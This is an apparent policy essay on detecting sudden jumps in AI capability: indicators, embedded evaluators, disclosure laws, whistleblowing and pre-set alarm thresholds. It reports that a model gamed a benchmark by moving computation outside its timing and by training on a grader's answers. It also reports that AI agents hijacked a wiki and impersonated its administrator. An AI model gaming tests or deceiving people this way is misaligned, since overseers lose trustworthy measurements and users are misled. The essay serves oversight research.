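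Competition widens the gap in their simulations. A company that fears losing a race to market spends heavily on tests at first and then cuts back. The early tests track the danger well for a while, which makes the system look reliable, but then models become too capable for the tests and the estimate falls behind. The researchers assume this fall in spending based on earlier work on technology races, so the simulations show its consequences but don't establish that companies behave this way.

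The model also leaves out false alarms, which are half of the trade-off in the cumulative-sum test. Bova and colleagues also could not work out detection rates from the published evaluations they examined, including METR's. Their percentages are therefore illustrations. The ranking of the cases is more useful, and it suggests that a company worried about a threshold should ask how many of its tests lie beyond that threshold.

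### Other indicators

Scores on checkpoints saved during training offer the earliest look at a new model, but a model can also score high by exploiting the test. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic caught it moving a computation outside the timed part of a program. In a forecasting task, the model found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, but a monitor that read scores automatically might have reported a leap in capability.

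An index score also lags in a way that more data can't fix. As Anthropic explains, a new model's score reflects the research that went into building it, including any help from earlier models. The new model's own effect on research appears only in its successors' scores. Measures of how much AI contributes to research could in principle reveal an acceleration before those successors exist.

Staff surveys are the quickest such measure, but they are hard to interpret. Of 18 people whom Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it held none this time. Technical staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Todd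 doubted this because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd also cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times.

Even an accurate figure for productivity uplift would have to be converted into a pace of progress. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times the one reported. Cotra later calculated that it would take a 4- to 10-fold uplift. A survey result of 15-fold would therefore be far below Anthropic's threshold but well above Cotra's.

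Some indicators can be tracked from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 21 organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. This signal came two months after the model's limited release and four months after Anthropic's staff began using it. The count also depends on how many people have access to the model and how hard they look for flaws, and it covers only cybersecurity, where the model was unusually strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in building working attacks, which a general index would partly hide by averaging it with results from other fields.

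Todd favours revenue as a measure because it is harder to fake than a benchmark score. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The growth rate could rise like this without any company speeding up, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd points out that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

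Revenue can also be misleading. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but grew only 45% in the third. METR estimates that during that slowdown the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The price of renting AI chips might rise if AI workers became valuable enough for companies to compete for the hardware. It had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months, according to Todd. More demand from ordinary users, or a shortage of chips, would also raise the price.

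The table compares these indicators for a model that a company uses internally before selling it. The lead times are rough, and most are based on a few Anthropic models.

| Indicator | Lead time relative to the model's release | Who holds the data | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint scores | Weeks or months before | The developer | Models can cheat, and tests can be too easy |
| Internal index scores | About 6 to 16 weeks before | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | One high score fits both a jump and a change of pace |
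| AI's share of research work | Possibly months before the next model | The developer | It counts activity, which can grow without results |
| Staff surveys | Up to several weeks before | The developer | Samples are small, and people overestimate the help they get |
| Software flaws disclosed | About 2 months after | Affected organisations, then the public | Counts rise with access and effort, and cover one field |
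| Revenue | Months after | The companies, later investors and the public | Growth reflects market share, prices and chip supply |
| Chip prices | No clear lead | Cloud companies and their customers | Shortages and ordinary demand also raise prices |

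## Who must see the data, and on what terms

Developers hold almost all the indicators that could reveal an abrupt change before a model's release. Outsiders can see these indicators only if the developer gives them access, a law requires the developer to report the data, or an employee passes it on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A jump in capability could also appear first in a training checkpoint, or in a model the company never releases.

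In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged something similar for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower pilots for four organisations. The table compares METR's terms with those of Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour.

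| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and term | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Company's control over the report | Can require some redactions but can't veto publication | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

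The METR terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-level". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

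Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but said they did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than promised. For example, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Written rules may at least reduce the uncertainty about talking to auditors that followed October's firings.

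The pilots' subject matters more than these restrictions for detecting an abrupt change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and the fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of these projects has been announced as a study of how fast capabilities are rising. An evaluator might notice a jump anyway, but Transluce could not publish the finding if the jump occurred in an internal-only model.

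Anthropic's arrangement could therefore make up for two losses, because METR can both look for a change and report it. OpenAI's pilots mainly improve the measurement of misbehaviour. Both arrangements can be slow. Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months, and METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared almost four months after the date it covered. An evaluator with permanent access could avoid much of this delay by publishing a few agreed numbers every month and the full analysis later.

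### Verdicts without evidence

Redaction limits even the better arrangement. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the evidence missing from METR's assessment of the company's research. A week later Anthropic refused to provide it. Its reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), repeated the company's earlier reasons for the redactions.

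Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its scientific judgement. They could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which they can't do from a verdict alone. Publishing the evidence would therefore make findings easier to believe, as well as making them public.

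An earlier exercise shows that companies can accept this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The report came out in May, about two months after the assessment ended.

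Readers therefore got much more of the important evidence than they did in November. This may be because evidence that a company's agents misbehave is less useful to competitors than evidence about how the company speeds up research. A joint report also means that no company has to disclose alone.

According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has proposed that developers routinely share more about training and internal capabilities, even for models they don't release. Information too sensitive for the public could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. In 2025 METR also advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. Under such a system, a company could keep its training method from the public while still telling some outsiders that progress had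 doubled.

The AI Futures Project makes a much more radical proposal in *Plan A*, which would let everyone see nearly everything an AI researcher can see. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that this would be part of a deal between the United States and China. Such transparency would remove most opportunities to hide a warning, but the deal would be far harder to reach than a reporting rule.

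### Leaks and capture

Every organisation that receives secrets may leak them. If five organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models. Later, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

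金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes evaluators who handle sensitive material work in its offices on company devices. This protects secrets better than sending files to four outside organisations.

Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says METR is too small, has social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away for writing a critical report.

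METR openly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November, which is some evidence against capture. It also has other funding. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. But these disagreements don't show what would happen if a finding threatened to stop a training run worth billions. A law could remove much of the pressure by having a public body choose the evaluator for a fixed term and paying the evaluator from a levy on all large developers.

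Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. More staff would answer one of Gyges's objections, but a firm with a large commercial partnership may have more to lose by publishing bad news.

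### Legal duties in December 2026

Laws can require companies to report even when they would rather say nothing. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
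| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who assess or manage the gravest risks | Adds no protection of its own | EU whistleblower rules apply |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring the data that would reveal an abrupt change. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. If a change happens at a random point in the quarter, the next report is about six weeks away on average. That is short compared with the months it takes to distinguish a change of pace from noise.

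But the summaries concern risk, so a company could report that risk remains low without giving the index scores that show its research has sped up. The incident deadlines don't help either, because a sudden rise in capability isn't an incident. Under California's SB 53, an incident mostly requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did. Since the agents deceived the wiki's users and apparently injured nobody, the case may well have fallen outside California's definition.

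The EU code asks companies to estimate when they will first build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, an estimate that is closer to an early warning. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act. The Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so most of its duties may not apply to a model used only inside a company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

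The penalties also differ greatly. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times that share. A company that expected to lose a month's lead by disclosing a result might choose to pay California's fine instead.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks who reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. An engineer outside that group who sees a strange training curve and puts the chance of a jump in capabilities at 15% may have no protection. Early warnings often come from people who are this unsure. Anthropic's stock-market listing adds federal protection for staff who report suspected securities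 fraud, but not for those who report general worries about capabilities.

A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though an order can't repeal a state law by itself. In the newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can provide access quickly, but it gives an excluded evaluator no legal right to that access.

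### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei set out a stricter federal system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. White describes this wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps create more capable AI.

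Under the legislation, the company would no longer decide whether to admit evaluators, which would address the objection that Anthropic can expel METR. The waiting period would give testers time to repeat measurements on a model whose capabilities seemed to have jumped, though rarely enough to establish that the pace of progress had changed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the industry they regulate instead of the public. Compliance costs can contribute to this by favoring large companies. A $20 million annual bill is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can also help write tests that suit their own models.

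The objection is strongest against the power to block training, where officials would have wide discretion and established companies would have the best lobbyists. It is weaker against reporting duties with a revenue floor like California's. The waiting period would also bind the leading companies first, since they have much stronger models to hold back. A rule that benefits Amodei can also benefit the public, so his motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

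### Reports without punishment

Aviation has a way of getting information from people who fear punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over. Its analysts read each report, may phone the person who sent it, and then remove identifying details. They enter the report in a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards.

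People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA normally waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation that involved no crime or accident, if the person filed a report within ten days and had no recent violations. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly, and the pilot's employer can't edit the report.

The system has collected more than two million reports, which shows that people use it but not how many crashes it has prevented. Better aircraft, training and instruments also made flying much safer over the same decades, and nobody can calculate how common a hazard is from voluntary reports. Better evidence that the rules change behaviour comes from Denmark, which introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year under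 the new rules.

An AI version could let staff tell an independent body about a surprising result, a cancelled test or pressure to soften a report. It would mainly repair the third loss. But it would be harder to run than the aviation system, because removing names might not hide who made a report. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or direct aircraft, whereas perhaps a dozen see a frontier model's first scores. The body could limit itself to publishing combined findings, such as that two of five companies had seen gains well above trend. Even then, staff at those companies might guess the source.

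The FAA can waive its own fines, but an AI researcher mostly fears losing a job, equity or future employment. The law would therefore have to stop employers from punishing good-faith reports, even if they revealed confidential data to the reporting body and later proved wrong. Pilots also usually report their own mistakes, while AI staff would often report their employer's, so companies might resist a system that airlines have learned to accept.

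### Choosing the rule before the data arrive

None of these channels helps much if the company can decide what the result means after seeing it. Suppose a company's pace really has doubled, and it has five defensible ways to estimate the change, each with a standard error of 0.3 and independent errors. If the company reports the lowest estimate, it will report on average that its pace rose by a factor of about 1.65. If it picks the highest to impress investors, it will report a factor of about 2.35.

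Fixing the measure, the threshold and the judge in advance removes this choice. In January, for example, a company and its evaluator could deposit with a regulator a list of benchmarks and a formula for combining them into an index. On the first day of each quarter, the evaluator would divide the index's slope over the past year by its slope over an agreed baseline period. A ratio of 1.5 or more would trigger extra tests. With a standard error of 0.3, the ratio would reach 1.5 about 5% of the time if the pace had not changed, and about 95% of the time if it had doubled.

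Under this rule, Anthropic's private indicator of 1.97 in August would have triggered the extra tests, regardless of how the company worded its public summary. The evaluator would do the calculation, so managers could not postpone it to meet a release date.

A fixed rule can still become outdated, because benchmarks saturate and developers may train models to do well on the listed ones. The agreement should include a procedure for replacing tests, such as running the old and new ones on the same models for two quarters before switching. The evaluator could also keep some questions secret. If the company asks for a looser threshold, the change could take effect a year after the request, too late to apply to a model already awaiting release.

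### A cheap first response

People will accept a sensitive alarm only if responding to it disrupts little work. The monitor in the earlier example raised 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 quarters. If the company stopped training after each alarm, it would stop needlessly 49 times, and its managers would soon look for ways to switch the monitor off.

If each alarm instead led to a week of independent tests with the same accuracy, and training stopped only if the tests confirmed the alarm, needless stops would fall from 49 to about 2 or 3. The tests would also miss about 3 of the 16 real changes. To miss fewer of them, the company could keep a moderate safeguard, such as tighter access to the model, until the next quarter's results arrive.

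A graded response could begin with these steps:

1. Within a week, a second team repeats the tests, the company saves more checkpoints, and the evaluator sees the results.
2. If the new tests agree, the company tells the regulator in confidence, tightens security and restricts the model's use in research.
3. If the evidence remains strong after a month, the evaluator publishes the finding and the company stops using the model to build its successor.

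Because the first step would do the company little harm, self-interest would also lead it to act early. In the earlier example, a company that bore all the harm from a false alarm but a tenth of the harm from a miss would wait until it was 50% sure. If a false alarm at the first step did it only a twentieth as much harm, it would act once it was about 5% sure. Even if the tests led to preventing only half the harm from a miss, it would act at about 9%, the same threshold as the public's in that example.

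### When companies stop looking

A duty to report bad results can discourage companies from looking for them, as METR acknowledged in its transparency proposal. Suppose a test gives a company information worth 0.1 units, but has a 20% chance of producing a result that the company must report, which would lose it 1 unit. On average the company gains 0.1 from the test and loses 0.2, so if it considers only its own interests, it won't run the test. Nobody then measures a warning sign that, without the rule, the company would have found but not reported.

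A first response that does the company little harm can reverse this calculation. If the company loses only 0.05 from a worrying result, its expected loss from testing is 0.01, well below the test's value. Where disclosure must lead to a large loss, the rule can require the test and treat a missing result as a crossed threshold. The company then loses 1 for certain if it skips the test, but has a net expected loss of only 0.1 if it runs it.

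Such a rule also lets outsiders notice when a result is missing. A company can hide a high score when outsiders don't know whether it ran the test, but if they know a result was due on 1 April, they can ask on 2 April why it hasn't appeared. The company could still run the test badly, with weak prompts or too little computing power, and report a low score on time. So the evaluator has to see the transcripts as well as the score, and be able to run the test again.
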